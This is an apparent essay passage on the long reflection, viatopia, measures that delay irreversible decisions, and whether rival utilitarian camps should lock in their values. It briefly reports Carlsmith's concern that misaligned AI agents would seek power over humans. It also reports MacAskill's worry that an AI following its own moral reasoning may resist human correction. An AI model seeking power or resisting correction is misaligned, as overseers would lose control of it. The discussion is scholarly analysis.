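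The conclusions of moral reflection deserve more weight the more reliable the reflection is. People who copy each other, or who all consult the same AI adviser, provide much less evidence than people who reach the same conclusion independently. And if careless groups have been outgrowing careful ones, a view may be in the majority only because its holders had more descendants.

If you are an anti-realist, other people's conclusions are not evidence of an independent moral truth, but you might still think you should value whatever you would value after ideal reflection. Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which Forethought cites. The idea is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about their own values. For example, a man might stop caring about his puppy's happiness if he learned that the puppy was an unconscious robot, and it seems right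 to say that he had been making a mistake.

The idea is much harder to apply when the ideal self is very different from you. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons it cannot explain to him. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, which the being calls a terrible mistake. The being may see something precious that he cannot, or it may have become an alien with no authority over him.

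Full information does not settle whether a change in values is insight or brainwashing. Your final values might depend on the order in which you learned things. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who reads it will later see the change as insight, but beforehand might reasonably call it brainwashing.

Intense experiences could change the views of both kinds of utilitarian. A suffering-focused utilitarian might become a classical one after a week in a machine that produces extraordinary bliss, and a classical utilitarian might become suffering-focused after a minute of torture. Each would then say that they finally understood what was at stake. If ideal reflection has to include both experiences, the result might depend on which came last.

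Choosing the method of reflection yourself may not solve this, because you may be as torn about methods as you are about values, and you could trust the wrong one. Asking which method you would choose after ideal reflection doesn't help much, because you would already need to know what ideal reflection is. A bad method can also lead you to approve of it. For example, if somebody brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips, you would probably be glad they had.

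Carlsmith concludes that your possible future selves have only as much authority as you decide to give them. That seems too permissive if it lets someone ignore every argument they dislike, but people can judge a method of persuasion partly by how it works. One test Carlsmith considers is whether the method could have persuaded you of anything. A charismatic speaker who could have convinced you of the opposite just as easily should worry you more than an argument that persuades you only through its content. But the test is imperfect, because people could have become just as attached to a different home town, and they rarely regret the attachment they have.

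A suffering-focused or classical utilitarian whose view lost out after reflection could regard this as a discovery, a loss, or some of each. Someone who would always call it a loss gains nothing from the moral part of reflection, and should support delay only for other reasons. Tomasik makes a similar point about advocacy, which he thinks appeals more to people who care about their current values than to people who want whatever smart, rational people would come to want.

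Delay could still help those people by letting them learn about the world. The man with the robot puppy would be right to want the facts even if no argument could change his values. Neither camp knows which animals and digital minds can suffer, or how intense happiness can become, and the answers could change what each recommends without changing its values. A suffering-minimiser who expected to lose the moral argument might still want to wait for this research, as long as the people making the final decision would care about the results.

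## Ways to postpone irreversible decisions and what waiting costs

Research into which minds can suffer, or how happy a mind can be, will help either camp only if nobody settles the long-term future before the results arrive. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity deliberately postpone irreversible decisions for a very long time.

### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord's strategy for humanity has three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security is a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) sets out Ord's arithmetic. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent per century, civilisation would last 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering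 an existential catastrophe. So people need institutions that keep reducing the risk before they can safely reflect for thousands of years.

In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill described a long reflection in which perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable. By then they would have much better technology and understand the world far better than we do. Other suggested lengths range from centuries to millions of years (EA Forum, *Long reflection*).

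In the meantime, people would not settle other star systems or build civilisation in one particular way. Ord would hold off on any action that could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of the future, such as genetically improving human biology. MacAskill would also rule out telling an AI system to find out what is right and then do it, which he calls reckless even though he is sympathetic to moral realism. He would prefer AI systems to offer arguments and leave the judgements to humans, perhaps handing over decisions very gradually.

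At the end, people might agree on an answer or compromise. MacAskill imagines one part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing while large parts of the rest pursue pure bliss. Both parts create good things, but a suffering-focused person would want to know what either does to prevent suffering.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents MacAskill's more general idea of a viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one proposal for a viatopia, but there could be others. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will help.

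MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, which aims at an ideal final society, and with protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias look dystopian to us, and ours would probably look just as bad to our descendants. Protopianism gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence.

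His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. These help a society achieve whatever it wants, so they are not necessarily good for someone who expects it to want the wrong thing. A strict suffering-minimiser who expects a viatopia to choose expansion might prefer it to be less well equipped.

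### Measures that buy time

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests practical ways to delay decisions and warns that many of his ideas may be misguided or even harmful.

The broadest measure is to slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, because this would postpone many pivotal decisions at once. MacAskill thinks the leaders of the United States and China would both want to slow a very rapid explosion, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever is now in charge. But each country could gain by secretly breaking an agreement to slow down. He is somewhat hopeful because spies would probably discover the cheating, and countries that expect to deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to keep their word.

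The leading country could choose not to pool its companies' computing power. Pooling would roughly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. The country could also keep humans involved in AI research. An international agreement could limit how many chips or power stations each country builds per year. Rules about physical growth are more promising than rules about software because power stations are harder to hide from inspectors than new algorithms.

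Slowing down may require one country to be so far ahead that it can pause without losing its lead, and that country could then dominate everyone else. MacAskill suggests that the United States could offer China a share of the benefits in return for a clear lead. He argues that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. That is true for a government that mainly wants security and wealth, but a classical utilitarian who valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent, because the expected number of galaxies is the same. The deal might therefore be easier for ordinary politicians to accept than for a utilitarian ruler.

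Another measure is to make new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive agreements started five years later, and these came into force four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States. MacAskill thinks that expiry dates would suit rules about the rights of AI systems, the use of space and perhaps any project to build AGI. If AI systems come to do most of society's thinking, a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years.

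Expiry clauses make it easier to correct a mistake, but they can also remove a good protection. A ban on torturing digital minds would need renewing, and the minds it protects might have no vote. When an institution's powers lapse, people get their freedom back, whereas the lapse of a ban on an irreversible act lets anyone commit it. If a ban on settling space came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 95 per cent chance of being renewed each time, it would have only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

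MacAskill nonetheless wants to restrict activity in space, at least temporarily. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company with a brief technological lead could claim resources in the solar system and outgrow its rivals without fighting them. The restrictions could take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. A new treaty could also forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for verified scientific missions. MacAskill thinks such a clause could pass without much opposition, since the people who negotiate these treaties consider rapid expansion extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

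A temporary ban on space settlement postpones deciding who will own the stars and whether anyone should settle them, but it also prevents whatever good early settlers would have done. It doesn't control who will be strongest when it ends, so a country that spent the ban building up its industry on Earth could still claim almost everything on the first day.

The last measure is to distribute power over AGI. Several countries could develop it jointly, or one country could develop it while spreading power across several companies. Countries outside the United States could also strengthen their bargaining position. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and other democracies could build their own factories and data centres. MacAskill acknowledges that some of these steps could intensify an arms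 race.

Distributing power lets more people object to a lock-in, but it can make restraint harder. One commenter on the LessWrong post *How to make the future better* worried that philosophical progress might go off course more easily in a decentralised, competitive world. If so, spreading power could hinder the long reflection.

AI developers can help by training their systems not to assist a takeover. Belshaw reports in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* that Anthropic wants its Claude models to resist helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also makes irreversibility a factor in how Claude should judge the seriousness of a harm. It asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, since Claude talks to so many people that it could make their opinions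 more alike. Keeping those opinions independent would make moral reflection more reliable.

These principles are weaker than a law. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but accepts that Claude may not always live up to it, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic could also rewrite the document. The constitution may stop an outsider from using Claude to seize power, but it offers less protection against Anthropic's future leaders.

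### The problem of enforcing openness

A ban on settling space works only if someone can stop every group from breaking it. This illustrates what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas "to prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of values" (quoted in Overcoming Bias). For example, he considers international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, because a single dominant culture might suppress all the others.

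MacAskill hopes to lock in only the conditions for moral progress. A *Prospect* review of his book supports this and recommends broad "meta-values", such as a commitment to moral exploration, rather than a particular sexual or religious morality. But even a commitment to exploration excludes some people, and Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, argues that real moral pluralism means tolerating people who are closed-minded or dislike moral risk. He also asks who authorised MacAskill and his movement to act as humanity's legislators, when neither living nor future people have consented.

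MacAskill's best answer is that most people would benefit from the arrangement. If everyone could see that nobody would lock in their values, rivals would have less reason to race, cut corners on safety or go to war to stay ahead. This works only if the promise not to lock in values is credible, and enforcing it may require the power that people fear. Schliesser expects people who find the movement's aims repugnant to resist. Their resistance would matter to both kinds of utilitarian, because they are small minorities and could not impose a long reflection even if they agreed on one.

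Robin Hanson opposes the long reflection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argues that irreversible change is common, and that many small, correlated choices can add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. In his view, preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government. He adds that after centuries of this, many people might come to see a static society devoted to discussing values as the ideal one, and that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. For example, if fifty groups each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to end it, they would all agree in only about one vote in 200.

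Classical utilitarians have reason to fear an endless reflection because it would waste nearly all the happiness that space could hold. Strict suffering-minimisers might welcome one, since a gentle society that debated on Earth forever and never expanded would be close to the quiet future from the first section. Hanson's warning should therefore trouble suffering-minimisers only if the society was cruel or likely to become so.

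*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the disagreement to values. It argues that Hanson has little interest in steering the long-term future towards what people value now, so he sees the costs of the long reflection but not the benefits. This may explain part of Hanson's hostility, but it does not answer his objection, because someone who cares deeply about present values should also worry about a regime that never ends.

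Ord's own position is a better reply. He does not want a single world state, because it could make permanent totalitarianism more likely. He guesses that humanity could achieve security with only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. That sounds reasonable for weapons that could cause extinction, but less convincing for genetic enhancement, where enforcing a pause would mean supervising parents and clinics worldwide.

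Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, doubts that people could eliminate existential risks without first making momentous, irreversible decisions. The same objection appears on the EA Forum, with space settlement, global governance and cognitive enhancement as examples. People were supposed to discuss these issues during the long reflection, so humanity probably cannot finish making itself safe before it begins to reflect. Viatopia seems less vulnerable to this objection because it does not require such a strict order, though any viatopia would still need institutions that nobody could easily overturn.

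Hanson also concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. His criticism therefore applies much less to modest measures, such as a 20-year ban on claiming resources beyond the solar system, than to a 10,000-year pause on everything irreversible.

In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, Magnus Vinding criticises the long reflection from a suffering-focused point of view. He argues that civilisation will probably follow its immediate interests, and that we may be under an illusion of control if we believe we can choose a long reflection. Even if it happened, malevolent people might hijack it, or bad values might win for other reasons. Altruists who work towards it also have less time for more urgent tasks, such as preventing worst-case outcomes. He wants people to study their values now, and thinks a movement that hopes to influence the next million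 years should spend at least a few years mainly on research.

One can accept most of this and still support delay. A treaty that postpones space settlement by 50 years gives people time to do the research Vinding wants, and it doesn't depend on humanity ever agreeing to a long reflection. His point about priorities is harder to answer. If a suffering-focused group can either campaign for more time or make AI systems less likely to cause extreme suffering, the AI work may do more good, especially if the campaign will probably fail.

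### Whether a pause would improve moral thinking

Delay is valuable only if people use it well, and a society sheltered from practical pressures might reason worse than one exposed to them. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world suffer for it in war, trade and engineering. Without those pressures, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or useful for attacking outsiders. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at each other's expense, and they would use moral arguments to claim a bigger share. The essay cites Japan under its policy of isolation as a society that shut out the world without making great advances.

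According to the essay, MacAskill may not intend to stop economic growth. His later list for a viatopia, which includes abundance and technological capability, suggests that he doesn't. But any limit on space would eventually limit growth, and a cap on national populations would cause problems much sooner. People might rush to move to a popular country before it filled up, and a country whose population was growing through births would have no humane way to enforce the cap.

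One commenter on the essay suggested that people often become dedicated altruists because they are desperate about the state of the world. A long reflection would begin after humanity had dealt with its worst problems, so fewer people might build their lives around an urgent cause. The main argument for giving suffering priority is its urgency, and people who have never seen severe suffering may find that argument less moving, though they might also judge it more calmly. Someone who expects calm people to underrate suffering has a reason to prefer a shorter pause, or one in which people keep a vivid record of past suffering.

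The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested to MacAskill that if moral progress is a random walk and we have been lucky so far, another thousand years could make our values worse. MacAskill replied that it isn't a random walk, because the best arguments influence what people believe, though unfortunately only weakly. The long reflection is meant to give those arguments time to change people's minds before anybody does something drastic. But the weaker their influence, the longer the reflection must last and the more protection it needs from stronger influences.

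### What each camp loses by waiting

For a classical utilitarian, delay may matter much less than the risk of losing the whole future, even though it loses many potential lives. On Bostrom's estimate of 10^14 potential lives lost per second, waiting 10,000 years would lose about 3 × 10^25 lives. If civilisation could use the available resources for a billion years, this is a hundred-thousandth of the total. Reducing the chance of losing the whole future by one percentage point would save, in expectation, a thousand times as many lives as the delay would lose. Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", which Forethought quotes, therefore makes minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for total utilitarians who are neutral about risk. MacAskill similarly argues that even a million years of long reflection would be very little time, because the Earth has half a billion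 to a billion years left and the stars will last far longer.

A strict suffering-minimiser who expects space settlement to cause suffering sees delay as a small gain. But by waiting, they lose the chance to end present suffering sooner. At today's rate, factory farms alone would kill about 3.5 × 10^13 land animals over five centuries. That number is tiny next to the 10^18 terrible lives in the vast future, but these deaths are certain unless people change their behaviour. Someone who thinks we may never sacrifice victims for a larger benefit could reasonably refuse to accept the harm to these animals for the sake of better decisions.

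The harm done by waiting depends heavily on what people postpone. Slower AI development could delay cures for painful diseases and cheap meat grown from cells, which would be bad on both views. A ban on settling other star systems would delay neither. People can also work on present problems while they wait, and MacAskill suggests that humanity could fix particularly bad ones, such as poverty, on the way to the long reflection.

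For both camps, the largest danger is probably that someone destroys civilisation or seizes control of it during the wait. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a 10,000-year reflection. A simple model shows how this risk limits the ideal delay. In the model, a perfect decision is worth 1, an immediate one is worth 0.5, and each century of reflection halves the remaining shortfall, so the decision is worth 0.75 after one century and 0.875 after two. The model also assumes that the danger ends once people decide.

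| Risk of losing control per century | Best delay if losing control is worth 0 | Best delay if it is worth −1 | Best delay if it is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 840 years | 740 years | 500 years |
| 1% | 510 years | 410 years | 170 years |
| 5% | 290 years | 190 years | None |

The numbers are invented, but the best delay is always far below 10,000 years. It depends on how fast people learn and how dangerous waiting is, and hardly at all on how long the stars will burn. Good AI advisers might help people learn in decades what would otherwise take centuries, which would make the best delay even shorter.

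The table also shows that people who most fear a cruel regime should accept the shortest delay. A suffering-focused person may well belong in the last column, because they may think such a regime is many times worse than any honest mistake. A classical utilitarian who mainly fears extinction belongs in the first column. So even if both want to wait, they may disagree about how long, unless they can first make the wait safer. If the risk of losing control fell from 1 per cent per century to 0.1 per cent, the best delay in the last column would rise from 170 years to 500, about as long as the classical utilitarian would have waited at the higher risk.

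The model assumes that a decision ends the danger, which is true only if people can carry out the decision. If a hasty decision set off a war over control of the stars, deciding early would be riskier than the table suggests, and both camps should wait longer.

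## The case for locking in one's own values

A group that fears losing control during a long wait could end the wait by locking in its own values. If it had the power to do this and its values were right, it is hard to see why it should hold back. One reason to hold back is Premise 3 of the argument against early lock-in, which is that neither camp can secure its preferred lock-in without unacceptable drawbacks and risks.

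MacAskill wants to keep the future open, but he sees the appeal of locking in one's own values. In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, he writes that having power in the future helps you protect or promote whatever you value. Not locking in your values "might seem morally reckless" if fascists could take over later. He adds that a fascist could say the same about communists and liberal democrats.

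Power helps with almost any goal, and Joe Carlsmith said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it is useful for lots of values almost by definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the fear that highly intelligent AI agents with bad objectives would seek power over humans for this reason. A utilitarian with good objectives has the same incentive to seek power.

A view without power can also die out without anyone refuting it. MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them that killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. If AI lets one group enforce its values indefinitely, the groups that lose may never get another chance to promote theirs.

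A group can lock in its values and still wait for the facts before acting, which weakens the option-value objection to lock-in. In the example of a civilisation deciding whether to settle space, classical utilitarians who locked in their values could still find out whether expansion would go well before choosing, which is worth 40 to them. If values were left open, and classical utilitarians, suffering-minimisers and indifferent people were equally likely to make the later decision, waiting would be worth only 21.7 to classical utilitarians. For suffering-minimisers, locking in their values is worth 0 and leaving values open is worth −18.3. Each camp therefore does better by locking in its own values, as long as doing so requires no sacrifice and it is right about ethics.

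In Forethought's essay on how to make the future better, MacAskill describes another advantage of concentrated power. Suppose the future is good only if people meet five challenges, such as treating digital minds well and sharing out space fairly. If different people handle each challenge, with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of meeting all five is about 3 per cent. A single ruler who has a 40 per cent chance of getting everything right, and otherwise gets everything wrong, makes a good future far more likely, despite being less likely to meet any one challenge.

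This helps the classical utilitarian more than the suffering-minimiser. The separate decision-makers cause 2.5 failures on average and the ruler causes three, so the ruler causes more suffering on average if each failure adds the same amount.

### What each camp would lock in

A classical utilitarian would want to turn the universe's resources into happiness as efficiently as possible. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* explains why this would alarm most people. It suggests that most people would object even to filling the universe with simulated people who make art, learn things and pursue goals. Maximising pleasure would probably produce something very unlike a human life.

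A lock-in by classical utilitarians might alarm even other classical utilitarians, since people who accept the theory can still disagree about which experiences are best. A classical utilitarian therefore can't assume that the values their camp locked in would match their own.

Suffering-focused people could seek a permanent ban on creating extreme suffering, or a permanent ban on expansion. Their preference may depend on whether they consider the absence of sentience bad or neutral. Vinding (2022) notes in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* that this view can determine whether someone should push for larger or smaller future populations.

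For a classical utilitarian, a ban on expansion would be far worse than a ban on extreme suffering. The vast future, with 99 happy lives for every terrible one, scored 9.8 × 10^19. Suppose a ban on extreme suffering prevented all the terrible lives but required so much policing that a tenth of the happy lives never existed. The result would still be worth about 91 per cent as much as the vast future. A ban on expansion would leave something like the quiet future, which is worth about a ten-billionth as much as the vast one.

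But even the milder ban raises the enforcement problem again, because someone would have to inspect every computer that could run a suffering mind, in every settled star system, for as long as civilisation lasted.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Critics of negative utilitarianism think its followers would go further than a ban. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, imagines a ruler with a weapon that can instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. If nobody uses it, the people now alive will certainly suffer somewhat before they die. A ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would therefore have a duty to use it, an act Smart considers wicked. Since human extinction counts as lock-in, this ruler is an extreme case of locking in one's own values.

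Smart was responding to Karl Popper, who had suggested aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Popper also accepted the principles "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", which seem to condemn the ruler. Smart answers that we oppose even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, but there would be no long run after the explosion. By the same reasoning, if the main objection to seizing power is that it usually ends badly, someone who is sure that their own lock-in will end well has no reason to hold back.

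In reply, Knutsson argues in *The world destruction argument* (2019) that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, faces objections at least as strong. He compares five cases in which someone can kill everyone painlessly.

| Case | Theory that makes the killing right | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary world | Negative utilitarianism | It prevents all future suffering |
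| A paradise with some mild suffering | Negative utilitarianism | Even mild suffering counts |
| A world whose future holds more suffering than happiness | Traditional utilitarianism | The total would otherwise be negative |
| An ordinary world, with slightly happier beings to replace everyone | Traditional utilitarianism | The total rises |
| A paradise without suffering, with slightly happier beings to replace everyone | Traditional utilitarianism | The total rises |

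The replacement cases matter most here because advanced AI could make them real. Suppose that killing ten billion contented people would make the vast future better by one part in a billion. That improvement is worth 9.8 × 10^10, nearly ten times as much as their lives. A classical utilitarian ruler who was certain of these figures and followed the theory strictly would kill these people.

A traditional utilitarian could say that their theory requires killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson answers that nobody has explained how to count possible situations, and that some count only against traditional utilitarianism, such as those where the replacements would have more happiness but also more suffering. He also thinks that killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, is less objectionable than killing to create more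 happiness.

Knutsson doubts that happiness has any positive value. He says he cannot detect an experience of his own that was above neutral, and that even his major accomplishments mostly brought relief. Many people would describe their best moments differently, and for them the happiness of the replacements might count for more. But they can be horrified by the replacement without sharing his view of happiness.

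Both kinds of utilitarian can reply that killing everyone would almost never be best in practice. A strict suffering-minimiser has to consider which civilisation might settle space in humanity's place. Knutsson adds that AGI may be the most feasible way to cause human extinction, and that it might create vast numbers of suffering minds as it expanded. A traditional utilitarian has to consider that the replacement might fail and leave nothing good behind, so Knutsson thinks a careful, peaceful approach to AGI would plausibly be best on that view.

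Another common reply is that utilitarians should follow ordinary moral rules, because people who calculate the consequences of each act tend to do worse. Knutsson finds this unsatisfactory for both theories. If killing everyone would have the best consequences, both theories still imply that it is right. And a rule that is useful for most people may not be best for a president, a dictator or a corporate leader when the stakes are vast. Such leaders are also the people most likely to be able to lock in their values.

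Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to avoid Smart's conclusion by basing negative utilitarianism on needs rather than pleasure and pain. Less strict suffering-focused views can also avoid it if they let happiness outweigh mild suffering or forbid killing to improve the total. Knutsson seems right that the strict versions of both theories are about equally vulnerable, but people who hold neither view still have good reason to resist an attempt by either camp to take control.

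### Being wrong about ethics

Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian. If he had been able to lock in his values then, he would have committed the future to values that he now thinks give suffering too little weight. Anyone who hopes to lock in their own values could later change their mind in the same way.

Locking in one's own values can still be justified even if they might be wrong. Suppose that locking in the correct view would achieve all of the future's potential value and locking in a wrong view none of it, while an open future would achieve 5 per cent, the low end of MacAskill's estimate. Anyone more than 5 per cent confident in their own view should then lock it in if they can. MacAskill's pessimism about an open future therefore strengthens the case for lock-in.

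However, that confidence has to extend to the details. Suppose a classical utilitarian is 80 per cent sure of the theory but also has to answer ten independent questions about which minds and experiences to create, with a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right. Their chance of getting everything right is only about 2 per cent, so they should leave the future open. They could lock in the theory and leave the details to later generations, but only if those generations would be free to reflect and likely to reflect well.

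A ban on extreme suffering is more robust, because it involves fewer details and loses less if it is a mistake. In the example above, a classical utilitarian would lose only about 9 per cent of the vast future, while a suffering-focused person who wrongly banned expansion would lose nearly all of it. Moral uncertainty is therefore a strong reason not to make the universe as happy as possible in one particular way, or to keep civilisation small forever, but a much weaker reason not to impose a narrow ban on torture.

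MacAskill also thinks people should doubt whether they would use power as nobly as they expect, and whether they can tell who is responsible enough to have it. He presents this as healthy self-scepticism and doesn't estimate how often power corrupts. But even a modest rate would matter, because a lock-in would remove the people who could correct a corrupted ruler.

### Losing a race

Most groups that try to take control will fail, and the attempt may make things worse for everyone. Suppose each of three equally strong groups scores locking in its own values at 100, a rival locking in theirs at 0, and an open future at 50. If all three race, the chance of a catastrophe worth 0 is 30 per cent, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. A group that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of winning and otherwise gets 0.

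| | The other two race | The other two hold back |
|---|---|---|
| You race | 23 | 90 |
| You hold back | 0 | 50 |

Each group does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all three would do better if nobody raced. The harm of a race therefore gives all of them a reason to want an agreement they can enforce, but it doesn't by itself give any single group a reason to stop.

This changes if some outcomes are much worse than losing. Suppose the catastrophe is a cruel regime that a suffering-focused group scores at −500, and the chance of it rises from 20 to 30 per cent if the group joins the race. When the others are already racing, holding back has an expected value of −100 and joining about −127. The group should stay out, even though a rival will then probably win.

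In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith observes that people who worry about AI takeover often lose patience with anyone who asks whose values the AI should have. He agrees that the question could divide people and encourage a race for control, and that it won't matter if everyone dies. But he thinks the question is fair, since some humans, such as Stalin, would also be terrible at steering the future.

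MacAskill gives two more reasons to cooperate. The first is practical, that people usually achieve more by working towards things others also want. The second is that he thinks we should often act as if we didn't know which group we would belong to, in which case we would want to make the future better for everyone instead of giving one group a larger share. Someone who simply wants the best outcome by their own values could accept the first reason and reject the second.

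Some decision theorists would find the case for holding back harder to reject. Knutsson describes a kind of reasoning in which your choice is evidence about what similar agents will do elsewhere in a very large universe. If you act ruthlessly, you should expect more of them to act in ways you would hate. Applied to the race, this means comparing 23, the result if everyone races, with 50, the result if everyone holds back. The reasoning depends on how similar the others are to you, and a fanatic may not be similar enough.

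### Acting alone

Suppose ten groups could each lock in their values without anyone's permission, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its plan is good enough. The chance that at least one of them will go ahead by mistake is then 65 per cent. This is called the unilateralist's curse. The group that acts is likely to be the one that has most overestimated its plan, so a group that is alone in wanting to act should become more suspicious of its own reasoning.

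The curse is strongest when the groups want the same thing but disagree about the facts. A suffering-minimiser already knows why classical utilitarians would not ban expansion, so their refusal is little evidence that a ban would fail to reduce suffering. If other suffering-minimisers also refuse, that is a serious reason to think it would fail.

Many people in both camps would not seize power, because they think some acts are wrong even when the results would be good. They may refuse to kill, or to rule people without their consent. For them, the argument for locking in their own values fails whatever the odds of success. A strict utilitarian can treat such rules only as useful habits, and Knutsson's point about leaders suggests that these habits might fail when they matter most.

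None of this rules out seeking influence. MacAskill notes that abolitionists, suffragists and civil rights campaigners spent decades building influence, and most people now admire them for it. He prefers methods that are more likely to succeed if you are right than if you are wrong, such as public argument. Those campaigners also left their opponents free to respond, unlike someone who locks in their own values.

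### Whether to seek power or improve the future

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare seeking power with more cooperative work. They first suppose that people's values would never converge, even under good conditions. In their example, you hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all the power. Spending your life increasing your power a hundredfold would raise that fraction to a millionth.

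They then suppose that a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge in their values. They give humanity an 80 per cent chance of survival and assume that, if it survives, the future will achieve 10 per cent of its potential. Raising the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point would add one part in a million to the expected value of the future. Raising the value of the surviving future by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would add nearly as much. They think a dedicated person could do better than this, and conclude that the best cooperative work would have more impact if values converge than seeking power would if values don't.

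The comparison leaves out how likely values are to converge. Suppose your cooperative work would raise the value of the surviving future by a thousandth of a percentage point if values converge, a gain of eight parts in a million, but would achieve nothing if they don't. Suppose also that seeking power is useful only if they don't. Cooperative work is then better unless you are more than about 89 per cent sure that values will not converge. On these figures, someone who is 95 per cent sure should seek power.

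MacAskill has a further reason for discounting a world without convergence, though he and Moorhouse call this reason much more debatable. He expects that in such a world his own values after reflection would be closer to common sense and less concerned with scale, so he would care less about how distant galaxies turned out. A classical utilitarian who is certain to keep valuing every galaxy equally cannot use this argument.

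The calculation is also designed for someone with very little power. The head of a leading AI company might hold a thousandth of all power and be able to seize a tenth. If value rises in proportion to power, success would be worth nearly a tenth of total control, or about 100,000 times the gain in the original example. Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for people who can enormously multiply their power. But these are the only people who could lock in their own values, and the calculation gives them little reason not to.

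A strict suffering-minimiser can't use the figures. Such a person may see no benefit in raising the chance of survival, and a future that achieves 10 per cent of its potential happiness might contain any amount of suffering. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse acknowledges that the essays don't discuss futures that are worse than nothing. He says he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or can be ignored.

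We can redo the calculation for suffering, with invented numbers. Suppose the future will contain 10^18 terrible lives, spread evenly over its resources, and that whoever controls a share of the resources can prevent the suffering in that share. Increasing one's share from a billionth to a ten-millionth would then prevent about 10^11 terrible lives, while persuading others to adopt protections that require little of them and reduce suffering by a millionth would prevent 10^12.

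Persuasion is ten times better in this example. It doesn't require anyone to converge on a suffering-focused view because, as Baumann argues, even slight concern for suffering can be enough when protections take few resources. So a suffering-minimiser who expects no convergence may still have a good reason not to seek power. That reason disappears if the people in charge want others to suffer, or care too little to give up even a tiny amount of resources to prevent it.

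### Building moral reflection into AI

People could give an AI system a method for finding a better moral view instead of locking one in. MacAskill thinks that a good enough method is probably easier to specify than a good enough set of values. An AI with a slightly wrong method may be able to correct it, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong view will tend to keep it. But he doubts that companies will build AI that is morally uncertain and motivated to do whatever is good. They will want its judgements to be predictable and uncontroversial, and an AI that follows its own moral reasoning may be less willing to let humans correct it.

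The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a superintelligent AI that would work out what people alive today would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. It would then act on those wishes to the extent that most people would share them.

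LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's view that if people's idealised wishes conflicted, the AI should keep acceptable paths open and "not try to decide itself". The wiki also reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. He thought he had confused a starting procedure for a friendly AI with a description of a nice place to live in his essay. Building such a system would be extremely difficult, and human values might not converge.

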